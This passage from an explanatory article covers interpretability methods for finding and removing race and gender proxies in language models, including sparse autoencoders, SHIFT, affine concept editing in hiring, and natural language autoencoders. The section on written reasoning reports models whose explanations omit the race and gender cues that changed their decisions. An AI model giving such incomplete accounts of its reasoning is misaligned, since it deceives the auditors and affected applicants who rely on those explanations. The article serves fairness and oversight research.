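| Nursing | 1 | 0 |
| Women | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Universities | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each of the three directions stands for a single concept, though neither activation does. To check for a concept, we multiply the layer's activations by the numbers in that concept's row, add the products, and replace a negative total with zero. If a text is only about women, the result is 1 for women and 0 for the other two concepts.

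This works less well when several concepts are present at once. If a text is about both nursing and women, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and each concept's total is 0.5 instead of 1. A network can pack many concepts into a few units only if most of the concepts are absent most of the time.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without anyone supplying the concepts. It writes a layer's activations, x, as a sum:

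x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each term is a latent. Its direction, v, is the same for every text, while its activation, f, measures how strongly it is present in the current one. The constant b is also the same for every text, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. If x̂ is the sum without ε, training minimizes:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖ + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first part is the reconstruction error, the distance between the rebuilt activations and the real ones. The second is a penalty on the latents' activations, and λ sets its strength (0.1 in this study). The penalty keeps most latents at zero for any given word. FICO used the same kind of penalty to remove connections from credit-scoring networks.

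Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders at many points in Pythia-70M, training each one on about two billion words and word fragments of general text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the layer had activations. Depending on the layer, an average of 3 to 215 latents were active at once, and the reconstructions did not capture 1–15% of the variance.

They also asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how easy the latents and hidden units were to interpret. Random hidden units averaged 33 and random latents 53. Among the 30 with the largest effect on the occupation classifier, hidden units averaged 36 and latents 82. The raters were machine learning researchers from an online group interested in AI safety, so other people might find latents harder to interpret.

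### Tracing what affects the answer

A feature circuit is a map of the latents that affect an output and the connections between them. To build one, researchers estimate how much the output would change if they set a latent's activation, a, to zero:

effect = m(with a = 0) − m(unchanged)

For the occupation classifier, m is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, so a positive effect means that removing the latent lowers that probability.

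Running the model again for every latent would take too long, but the gradient gives a quick estimate:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (0 − a)

If a latent's activation is 3 and the gradient is −0.2, the estimated effect is 0.6. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate estimate that averages the gradient at ten points between the current activation and zero, much as Integrated Gradients does for pixels. They kept the 67 latents whose effects were above a threshold.

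The same approach shows what a composite feature consists of. For a latent d and an upstream latent u that feeds into it, the effect of the connection is approximately:

(∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (0 − u)

When both coins are 1 in the two-coin network, whose output is h1 − 2·h2, the connection from coin A to h2 has an effect of −2 × 1 × (0 − 1) = 2, and so does the connection from coin B. These effects correctly identify both coins as inputs to h2, but they don't show how h2 combines them. Cutting either connection switches h2 off, so cutting both raises the output by 2, not by 4.

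In the biography classifier, many latents simply detected gendered pronouns or names. A few were related to professions, including one for nursing terms and another for science and academia. A more complex latent responded to words associated with women in women's biographies and made the language model more likely to produce "husband" or "née".

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced connections between latents in GPT-2 small, another small language model, and found later latents that merged the concepts of earlier ones. Their method, CircuitLasso, uses regression to predict each latent from the latents in the layer before it. It never intervenes in the model, so a connection may reflect only that two things tend to occur together. For example, it linked a latent for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst,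 which Yin and colleagues attribute to sentences that happened to contain both.

### Removing latents by hand

Marks and colleagues call their method SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

1. Find the circuit that explains the classifier's accuracy on the biased training data.
2. Have a person decide whether each latent is relevant to the task, by reading the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more or less likely.
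3. Ablate the irrelevant latents by setting them to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the logistic regression on the same biased data.

They judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant. Once most of the gender information is gone, the classifier can lower its loss mainly by using information about profession, so retraining on biased data is unlikely to restore its reliance on gender.

The table compares SHIFT with several alternatives on the balanced set. The last column shows the accuracy on profession for the group, out of four, that the classifier handled worst. The predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time.

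| Method | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Ablating the 55 hidden units most responsible for gender | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ablating the 55 latents most responsible for gender | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
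| Oracle (trained on balanced data) | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In the keyword method, a person lists 20 relevant words, such as "patient" and "tenure", and the classifier receives only the biography's similarity to each. Unlike SHIFT, the methods in the two rows with "most responsible for gender" used the balanced labels to choose what to ablate. Even with this advantage, removing hidden units worked much less well, probably because the units that carried information about gender also helped to identify professions. Ablating randomly chosen latents made almost no difference.

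Unlike a successful probe, these results are direct evidence of use, because the classifier's answers changed when SHIFT changed its internal features.

### Deleting the pronouns works too

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that the task was too easy to be a good test. Ten of the 55 ablated latents came from the start of the model, where it represents individual words before combining them. Ablating only those ten raised accuracy on profession to 85.6%, compared with 88.5% for all 55. Ablating only the other 45 raised it to 84%, but accuracy for the worst group was 58.5%, compared with 72.3% after ablating only the ten.

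The post also reports results for a much simpler remedy, deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies before training. A classifier trained on the biased data without these words reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group. That is about as good as SHIFT with retraining, and it doesn't require an autoencoder. However, the result depended on the layer, and accuracy was only 86.5% with activations from the layer that Marks and colleagues had used.

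So the classifier's gender feature was mostly a sum of obviously gendered words. SHIFT's success in removing it gives little evidence about whether the method could find a composite proxy whose parts all look harmless. A harder test would be something like a latent for race in clinical text, where nobody could write a short list of words to delete.

SHIFT has one advantage over deleting pronouns, which is that nobody has to suspect gender first. A person can find the gender latents by inspecting the circuit. In this case, though, a ranked list of the most influential words would probably also have revealed that the classifier relied on gender.

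### Replacing the person with a language model

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automated benchmark for comparing autoencoders. The score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

On this scale, SHIFT scored 0.86 in the original experiment, and 1.00 with retraining.

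Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, replaced a human in labeling what each latent was about. It received five texts that activated the latent and five words that the latent promoted. Its labels agreed moderately with human labels, scoring 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It often labeled latents as unrelated to the concept when they were related.

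The benchmark showed that a better autoencoder could make SHIFT simpler. Marks and colleagues had needed autoencoders at 16 places in the network to reach 88%, while Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% with a single "TopK" autoencoder in one layer. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents active instead of using a penalty to limit activity.

They also found that equally biased data didn't always produce the same shortcut:

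| Language model and professions | Matches gender, before | Matches profession, before | Matches gender, after | Matches profession, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor or nurse | 77% | 72% | 52% | 91% |
| Pythia-70M, architect or journalist | 86% | 63% | 53% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor or nurse | 64% | 86% | 83% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect or journalist | 69% | 80% | 94% | 55% |

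The classifiers built on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, relied mostly on profession, so there was less of a gender shortcut to remove. Karvonen and colleagues therefore ran the test in reverse, ablating profession latents to make the classifier better at predicting gender. The "after" figures are the best that any autoencoder achieved, so a typical autoencoder would do somewhat worse.

The training settings mattered too. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the Gemma classifier on larger batches of examples, its answers matched gender less than 55% of the time. Yin and colleagues built a classifier for the same professions on the same language model, and its answers matched gender 79.5% of the time and profession only 69.6%. An auditor therefore can't infer from biased data alone that a classifier uses the bias.

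### A faster search

Yin and colleagues repeated the professor-or-nurse test with CircuitLasso on three language models. For this test, they trained a classifier directly on the latents of one layer instead of tracing a circuit through several layers. A penalty set most of the classifier's weights close to zero. A person then examined the latents with the largest weights and removed those related to gender.

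| Accuracy on profession | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| Keywords | 83.3% | 90.1% | 94.7% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.7% |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as SHIFT and much faster. On Gemma-2-9B, it took 125 seconds, compared with 1,056 for SHIFT. These times don't include the work of reading the selected latents. CircuitLasso selected between 41 and 59 per model, and a person would probably need longer to read them than either computation took.

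The keyword method did almost as well on the largest model, and for the worst group it tied with CircuitLasso at 91.5%. It doesn't involve finding the proxy, because a person lists what the classifier *should* use. That list is easy to write for nurses and professors but would be harder to write for a task like predicting loan defaults, where nobody knows all the legitimate signals in advance.

Retraining mattered more on the Gemma models than on Pythia. Without it, SHIFT raised accuracy on Gemma-2-2B only from 69.6% to 72.8%. The same arithmetic as before implies that accuracy for male professors and female nurses fell from 99% to about 74%. Retraining brought overall accuracy to 94.2%, so the activations must still have contained plenty of information about profession, but the old classifier's weights no longer suited them.

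### Does gender have its own latent?

SHIFT can remove gender without harming the classifier only if the autoencoder has separate latents for gender and profession. That separation depends partly on chance. Research from 2025, cited in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026), found that autoencoders can learn different latents even when only their random starting weights differ.

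To measure this, Gadgil and colleagues took each latent in one training run and found the most similar direction in the other runs. A similarity of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. For large autoencoders on three language models, the average was between 0.20 and 0.37, and even a similarity of 0.37 corresponds to an angle of 68 degrees. Two auditors who trained their own autoencoders on the same network could therefore get quite different lists of latents, and an auditor who found no gender latent couldn't conclude that the network ignored gender.

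Gadgil and colleagues tried to solve this by combining eight autoencoders. In "naive bagging", they averaged autoencoders that had started from different random weights. In "boosting", they trained each new autoencoder on what the previous ones had failed to reproduce. Both raised the average similarity between runs to between 0.58 and 0.75. But neither did well on the automated version of SHIFT:

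| Score on the SHIFT benchmark | Professor or nurse | Architect or journalist | Surgeon or psychologist | Attorney or teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large autoencoder | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Naive bagging | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Boosting | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.029 |

Even at its best score, ablation closed less than 7% of the gap between the biased classifier and the oracle. The original SHIFT closed 86%, perhaps partly because it removed 55 latents from many parts of the network, while Gadgil and colleagues removed 20 from a single layer. But Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% accuracy using a single layer of the same language model, so the result seems to depend heavily on the autoencoder and on how many latents the researchers remove.

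Gadgil and colleagues suspect that naive bagging did worst because it produced many near-copies of the same latent. If each of the eight autoencoders had five latents for gender, removing 20 of the 40 would leave about half of the gender signal. The same could happen within a single large autoencoder, since larger autoencoders tend to split a broad concept into several specific ones.

The sparsity penalty can also encourage an autoencoder to merge concepts that a person would want to keep separate. Suppose the directions for "woman" and "nurse" are at right angles, and a text contains both with a strength of 1. Two separate latents would have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "female nurse" latent that points between them could reproduce the same activations with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. If the two concepts often occur together, a merged latent lowers the average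 loss.

This is especially a problem for proxies, because a model tends to learn a protected attribute when it correlates with something useful. Ablating the "female nurse" latent to remove gender also removes information about the profession, while keeping it leaves gender in the model. If the autoencoder also has a general latent for women, that latent may not activate on female nurses because the merged latent already covers them. Ablating the general latent would then miss the people for whom the correlation matters.

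Some concepts can't be represented by a single latent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, worked out when a standard autoencoder can represent a concept exactly. Each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept by itself only if a flat boundary separates the concept's examples from all others. Several latents can pick out a concept by all being active at once if no other example lies in the region that the concept's examples enclose.

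In the two-coin example, no flat boundary separates the cases where the coins differ (Z = 1) from those where they match, so one latent isn't enough. Two latents are:

- one that is active when A + B is above 0.5
- one that is active when A + B is below 1.5

Both are active only when the coins differ. On the scale that Datta and colleagues used for decision trees, each latent's association with Z is only 0.21, while the pair's is 1. A person who reads latents one at a time could easily judge both harmless. Checking every pair would be a huge task, because even the autoencoders for GPT-2 small have 32,768 latents per layer, or about 537 million pairs.

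For other concepts, even a joint test fails. Suppose a layer keeps only the sum of the coins, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The coins match when the sum is 0 or 2, but 1 lies between those values, so any set of latents that are all active at both 0 and 2 must also be active at 1. The autoencoder could have one latent for 0 and another for 2, but the auditor would have to recognize that together they represent matching coins. The theorems of Zhang and colleagues describe what an autoencoder could represent, but training may not find those solutions.

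Gender can also remain in ε, the part of the activations that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce. SHIFT leaves ε in place when it ablates latents, so a retrained classifier could in principle recover gender from it. CircuitLasso avoids this by giving the classifier only the latents. In the biography task, the retrained SHIFT classifier matched gender only 52% of the time, so it must have recovered little gender information from ε.

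Some evidence suggests that latents can separate a harmful use of an attribute from a harmless one. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) ablated latents in Gemma-2-9B to reduce its stereotypes about which professions go with which race or gender. Ablating latents chosen by their effect on the output reduced these stereotypes without making the model worse at recognizing demographic groups from names. For stereotypes about education, choosing latents by their correlation with the demographic group worked better. An auditor may therefore need to try both methods.

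## Language models that infer race from hospital notes and résumés

Deleting pronouns and titles from a biography removes most of the clues to the person's gender. Clues to race are harder to remove from hospital notes and résumés because they often have a legitimate purpose. A doctor needs to know about a history of cocaine use, and an employer wants to know where an applicant studied. Two studies from 2025 found internal features that represent race in language models that read such documents, then edited those features to see how the output changed. The edits worked much better on résumés than on hospital notes.

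### A latent for race in hospital notes

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights. They used discharge summaries from patients who had described themselves as Black or White. Doctors write these summaries when a patient leaves the hospital.

The researchers ran each summary through the model and passed the middle layer's activations through a ready-made sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 latents. Each latent has a separate activation for every word, so they kept only its highest value in each summary. They then trained a logistic regression to predict race from these values, with a penalty that set most weights to zero. In both models, the latent with the largest weight responded to mentions of African American ethnicity. That latent alone predicted race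 with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, which suggests that the latent also picks up other cues. The strength of this evidence depends on which patients' summaries mention race. If a tenth of the patients were Black and doctors mentioned race only for them, 43% of Black patients' summaries would mention it, and a latent that detected only those mentions would have an AUC of nearly 0.72. If half the patients were Black, the same latent would score only 0.54. Testing the latent on summaries that don't mention race would show how much it infers from other cues.

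The words that activate the latent are more direct evidence. It activates on "Black" and "African American", and on mentions of preterm labor and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common among Black women. But it also activates on mentions of incarceration, gunshot wounds, an altercation with the police, and cocaine use. Ahsan and Wallace found a latent with similar associations in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

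The researchers kept only the highest activation, so a single word like "incarceration" can raise a patient's score. The latent therefore differs from the crime-rate regression, which added up 58 inputs. The full logistic regression is closer to a composite proxy. Its other top latents, in one model or the other, responded to dementia, family relationships and descriptions of a patient as "interactive".

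The published labels for these latents were often misleading, because they were based on general text. One latent was labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it activated on heart valve replacements. Another had a label about highways, but it activated on words like "bypass" in descriptions of blood flow. For each latent, Ahsan and Wallace gave another language model the ten passages that activated it most and ten that didn't activate it, and had the model write a new description. An auditor who searched the published labels for anything related to race could miss a latent that tracks race only in medical text.

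### Raising the race latent

To find out whether the latent affects the output, Ahsan and Wallace used steering, which means raising or lowering an internal feature on purpose. They increased the race latent's activation, z, at each word:

new z = z + α × (activation of the strongest latent)

They then rebuilt the layer's activations from the latents and let the model continue. The factor α was 0.03 for the smaller model and 0.06 for the larger one. If the strongest latent had an activation of 200, the smaller model's race latent would go up by 6.

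The test used 500 summaries of hospital stays. The prompt told the model to state the patient's race, answer whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain the answer. Raising the latent for Black people increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Raising a latent for white people instead changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. With the latent for Black people raised, the smaller model described every patient as Black, and the larger one did so 78% of the time.

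These effects are very large, but they probably overstate how much a patient's race matters in ordinary use. Ahsan and Wallace chose α on a separate set of 100 summaries, favoring values that produced many "yes" answers without making the text less fluent. The comparison with white patients is also imperfect. The candidate latents in the middle layer activated on any use of the word "white", including "white blood cell", so the researchers had to use later layers.

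It is also uncertain what the latent represents. It activates on gunshot wounds and jail as well as on race, so raising it may suggest violence directly, without the model first inferring that the patient is Black. This resembles the merged "female nurse" latent, which can't be changed without affecting both concepts. The experiment shows that the model's representations of Black patients and violence overlap, and that the overlap can affect a prediction. Writing a patient's race into the notes and leaving the activations alone would better measure the effect of race itself.

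### Invented patients and real notes

Ahsan and Wallace next tried to reduce bias by setting the race latent to zero. In a simple test, they had the models invent a patient with a given condition, 500 times for each condition. The table gives the share of invented patients who were Black:

| Condition | Model | Unchanged | With an anti-bias instruction | With the latent ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
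| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation lowered the share by 34 points on average, and the instruction lowered it by 18. The right share is above zero, because fibroids and high blood pressure in pregnancy are more common among Black women. The test favored ablation, because Ahsan and Wallace picked conditions that strongly activated the latent. Some of the change might have come from the autoencoder's reconstruction errors, since the rebuilt activations replaced the originals.

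In the more realistic tasks, the model read real hospital notes to judge whether a patient was at risk of a condition, and written pain cases to decide whether to offer medication. Every patient in the pain cases should have received it. Ahsan and Wallace made a Black and a white version of each case by writing the patient's race into the text.

They measured the model's preference for "yes" over "no" as the difference between the two answers' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The gap in the table is this difference for Black patients minus the difference for white patients. They ablated seven race-related latents in the smaller model and nine in the larger one:

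| Task | Model | Gap before ablation | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | none |
| Risk of high blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Risk of uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Offering pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | none |
| Offering pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | none |

A gap of 0.15 would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 54%, and a gap of 0.51 would turn it into 62%. On the pain cases, the smaller model favored Black patients and the larger one favored white patients. Ablating race latents in five layers instead of one didn't help. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better, significantly reducing the gap in four of the five tasks. On the cocaine task, it overcorrected and made "yes" more likely for white patients.

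Ahsan and Wallace also report that ablation changed the logit difference by 3% or less, but that change isn't a good measure of bias. If the logit difference were 6.15 for Black patients and 6.00 for white patients, lowering the first figure to 6.00 would eliminate the gap but change that figure by only 2.4%. The small reductions in the gap are better evidence that ablation failed.

These tasks tested the effect of race stated in the notes. They don't show whether the models' predictions depend on race inferred from the other words, which is the concern with a composite proxy.

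### Hiring gaps that appeared with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview applicants for IT jobs. They used real résumés and changed only the name and pronouns, so any consistent difference in the decisions had to come from those changes. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

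With a simple job description, four open models treated the groups nearly equally, with gaps of less than 2 percentage points by race. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, one of the open models, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 with some individual instructions.

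Every gap favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that passages about diversity on Meta's page caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted those passages. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

Small changes to the task had unpredictable effects. With Meta's description, the three commercial models showed no measurable gap if they wrote a short explanation before answering. The gap returned when the models were also told to accept only applicants in roughly the top 10%. An employer who tests only one version of a prompt could therefore miss a bias that appears with another.

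### Finding a direction and moving it to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks edited the open models' activations without using a sparse autoencoder. They started with an existing set of artificial decision scenarios, about hiring, credit and other topics, in which names, pronouns or explicit descriptions signaled race and gender. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each of the two racial groups, then subtracted one average from the other to get a mean-difference direction, which points from one group toward the other. They divided each entry in this direction by the standard deviation of the corresponding activation, so that highly variable activations wouldn't dominate, and scaled the result to a length of 1.

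Call this direction u. For any activations v, the product ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far they lie along it. Let b be the midpoint between the two groups' averages on this scale. The edit is:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Suppose the averages are 40 for white applicants and 44 for Black applicants, so b is 42. The edit moves every applicant's activations to 42, so it subtracts 3u from those of an applicant at 45. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender and applied both edits at every word and every layer. This method, called affine concept editing, doesn't require an applicant's race when the model is in use. Residualization, which researchers used on chest X-ray models, does require it because it subtracts a different amount for each group.

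Moving everyone to the midpoint disturbs the activations less than setting the value to zero. Zeroing would also make everyone equal along u, but zero might be far from any value the later layers normally receive. In early tests, zeroing worked on two of the open models but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. Karvonen and Marks checked the models' general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They also measured how often the models accepted applicants, on average, in the realistic setting:

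| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Acceptance before | Acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

General ability fell noticeably only in Gemma 3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias, but this can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for that model. Even if the race and gender gaps were each 12 points, and the edited model treated everyone like the most favored group, the average acceptance rate would rise by only 12 points, so the edit must have changed something else about how the model judged résumés. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

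Like residualization, the edit can leave information about the attribute in the activations. In the two-coin network, the average of h1 is the same whether Z is 0 or 1, while the average of h2 is 0.5 when Z is 0 and 0 when Z is 1. The mean-difference direction therefore depends only on h2. Fixing h2 at its midpoint, 0.25, changes the network's output from h1 − 2·h2 to h1 − 0.5. The output now has the same average for both groups, but it equals 0.5 if and only if Z is 1, so it still reveals Z. Karvonen and Marks avoided this problem by measuring interview rates, which show what the model does with the remaining information.

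### Does a college signal race or prestige?

Removing names doesn't necessarily hide an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks tested this by anonymizing the résumés and adding one line listing membership in a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which have mostly white students. With Meta's description in the prompt, the open models favored applicants from Howard and Morehouse.

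A person's college can also indicate prestige, location and likely field of study. Karvonen and Marks reduced these differences by choosing schools of roughly similar standing, two in Washington and two in Atlanta. Their main argument that the models were responding to race is that editing the race direction greatly reduced the preference for Howard and Morehouse. They had learned that direction from separate scenarios, mostly from names and explicit descriptions, so editing it shouldn't have mattered much if the models had been responding to prestige.

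This is a strong argument, but the direction may contain more than race. Names that signal race can also suggest social class or a region, and a difference between averages includes anything that differs between the groups. An edit at every layer might also make a model less sensitive to colleges in general. A useful control would compare two colleges with similar student bodies but different prestige. If the edit removes only race, the model's preference between them should stay about the same.

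Prestige also seems unlikely to explain the direction of the preference. American college rankings generally place Georgetown and Emory above Howard, so a model that favored prestige would probably have preferred graduates of those two schools. Race is a better explanation, because the same models favored Black applicants when names were the only signal.

### Why editing worked better on résumés

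The two studies differ in many ways, so no single explanation is certain, but the extent of the edit probably matters. Ahsan and Wallace removed at most nine latents per layer from one to five layers, while Karvonen and Marks edited every layer. If a model stores race in several places, later layers can recover it from whatever an edit leaves behind.

How the researchers found the features may also matter. As with gender in the biographies, the latents a person picks out may not capture everything a model encodes about race. A mean-difference direction captures the average difference between the groups' activations, including small differences spread over thousands of units, and it doesn't depend on how an autoencoder divides up those activations.

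Ahsan and Wallace suggest another explanation, which is that race is more entangled with medical concepts in realistic clinical tasks. When a model invents a patient, it must choose a race, so a race latent can affect the answer quite directly. When it judges the risk of fibroids from a long note, race may already have changed how it represents the patient's symptoms. Undoing those changes could also remove medically useful information. An IT résumé has less content that overlaps with race in this way.

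The outcomes aren't directly comparable either. Karvonen and Marks counted changed decisions, while Ahsan and Wallace measured shifts in logits, many of which would be too small to change an answer. The obvious next experiment is to apply affine editing at every layer to the clinical tasks. If the editing also failed there, entanglement would be the likelier explanation.

The anti-bias instruction worked in the clinical tasks, but instructions may not be enough for hospitals. Instructions also worked in the hiring study until the prompts became more realistic, and Ahsan and Wallace didn't vary the surrounding details in the same way.

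### Written reasoning that leaves out race

Neither study found the bias in the models' explanations. Ahsan and Wallace searched the steered models' reasoning for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. In one example, the smaller model stated that the patient was African American, predicted belligerence, and gave stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition as its reasons. However, the prompt asked for the reasoning after the answer, so the model could only justify a decision it had already made.

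Karvonen and Marks also examined the reasoning that came before the answer. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender. They then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet, which has a mode trained for longer reasoning, in a setting where it chose to interview Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns changed the decision, but the reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

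One of these résumés came from an IT specialist with about 20 years of experience, mostly in the military. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, the model described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing a lack of experience at modern technology companies. One such pair could differ by chance, because language models don't always give the same answer twice, but chance can't explain a consistent gap over many résumés.

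In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks found latents related to race and gender in later layers while models were writing reasoning that mentioned neither, a hint that the missing information was available inside the models. They cautioned that they had tested few models and made many choices during the analysis, so the pattern might not hold up.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for biases that models don't state. It uses the same résumés, as well as applications for loans and university admission. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, the software writes two versions of every application, one that emphasizes the factor and one that removes it, and submits both to the model being tested. It then counts how often the decision changes in each direction.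 Another language model reads the written reasoning in the cases where the decision changed, and the software drops any factor that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of them. A remaining factor counts as an unstated bias if the decision changes significantly more often in one direction than in the other.

This definition allows a model to mention the attribute in some of its responses. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, or about 93 extra approvals among 2,500 applications. Its responses mentioned religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

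In hiring, five of the seven models had an unstated preference for women, and five had an unstated preference for applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. The effects were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than the 6 to 12 that Arcuschin and colleagues cite from the earlier study. They note that writing out reasoning tends to reduce the bias, and their strict statistical tests miss some smaller effects. Their study replicates the hiring gaps but could not test the edit, because its method uses only inputs and outputs.

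The models generally didn't mention race, but Grok 4.1 Fast was a partial exception. For one race-related factor, 67.5% of its ordinary responses mentioned race, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. One response described an applicant named Shanice as probably from an underrepresented minority. Grok's hiring decisions still showed small racial preferences that its responses didn't state. A mention of race also doesn't show that the model relied on it, since Grok's responses in loan decisions often described an applicant's background as irrelevant.

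The search also found a possible proxy. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, recommended interviews 4 percentage points more often when résumés showed stronger Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. A follow-up test suggested that the preference was partly about ethnicity or culture, not just speaking several languages.

Arcuschin and colleagues checked the method by instructing a model to apply 20 biases in each direction. When they also instructed the model to keep a bias out of its reasoning, the method detected 85% of the cases. But the method can test only the factors that the first language model proposes, and those would probably not include a combination of many ordinary details. The check on the reasoning also misses cases where a model cites a trait that stands in for the group. For example, it might not count praise for someone's work with an alumni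 network as a mention of race.

### Translating activations into text

If a model's reasoning doesn't mention race, an auditor can try to read its activations instead. *LatentQA*, for example, describes training a second language model to answer questions about them. But the auditor must already suspect race to ask whether the model has inferred an applicant's race, and the question may prompt the second model to guess.

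Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that doesn't need a question. It uses two copies of the language model under study. One turns the activations at a single word, h, into a written description, z. The other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt version, ĥ(z), accurate:

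loss = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

This formula doesn't require the description to make sense to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text, and added a penalty to keep the descriptions readable. The finished systems reproduced 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French reduced that share only slightly, so the descriptions don't seem to rely mainly on a hidden code.

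A sentence has an advantage over a sparse autoencoder because it can describe a combination of concepts that the autoencoder would split among several latents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* adds that earlier tools produced complex outputs that trained researchers had to interpret. In tests, the descriptions also revealed user characteristics that the model could infer from context, such as gender and occupation.

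An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes inferred a user's native language from very weak cues and answered an English message in that language. In one conversation that it answered in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly identified the user's first language as probably Russian, even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers used the descriptions to find faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the answer in the original language. Training on such examples rewards a model for guessing a person's native language from English text, much as biased labels can reward it for guessing race.

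A description is evidence that a model encodes something, but not that the model uses it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a model used the described information by editing the description, rebuilding the activations from both versions, and steering the model with the difference. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme, the model changed its rhyme about half the time. An auditor could similarly change "Black applicant" to "white applicant" in a description and check whether the hiring decision changed. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internal features, offers a public natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B, one of the models in the hiring study (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

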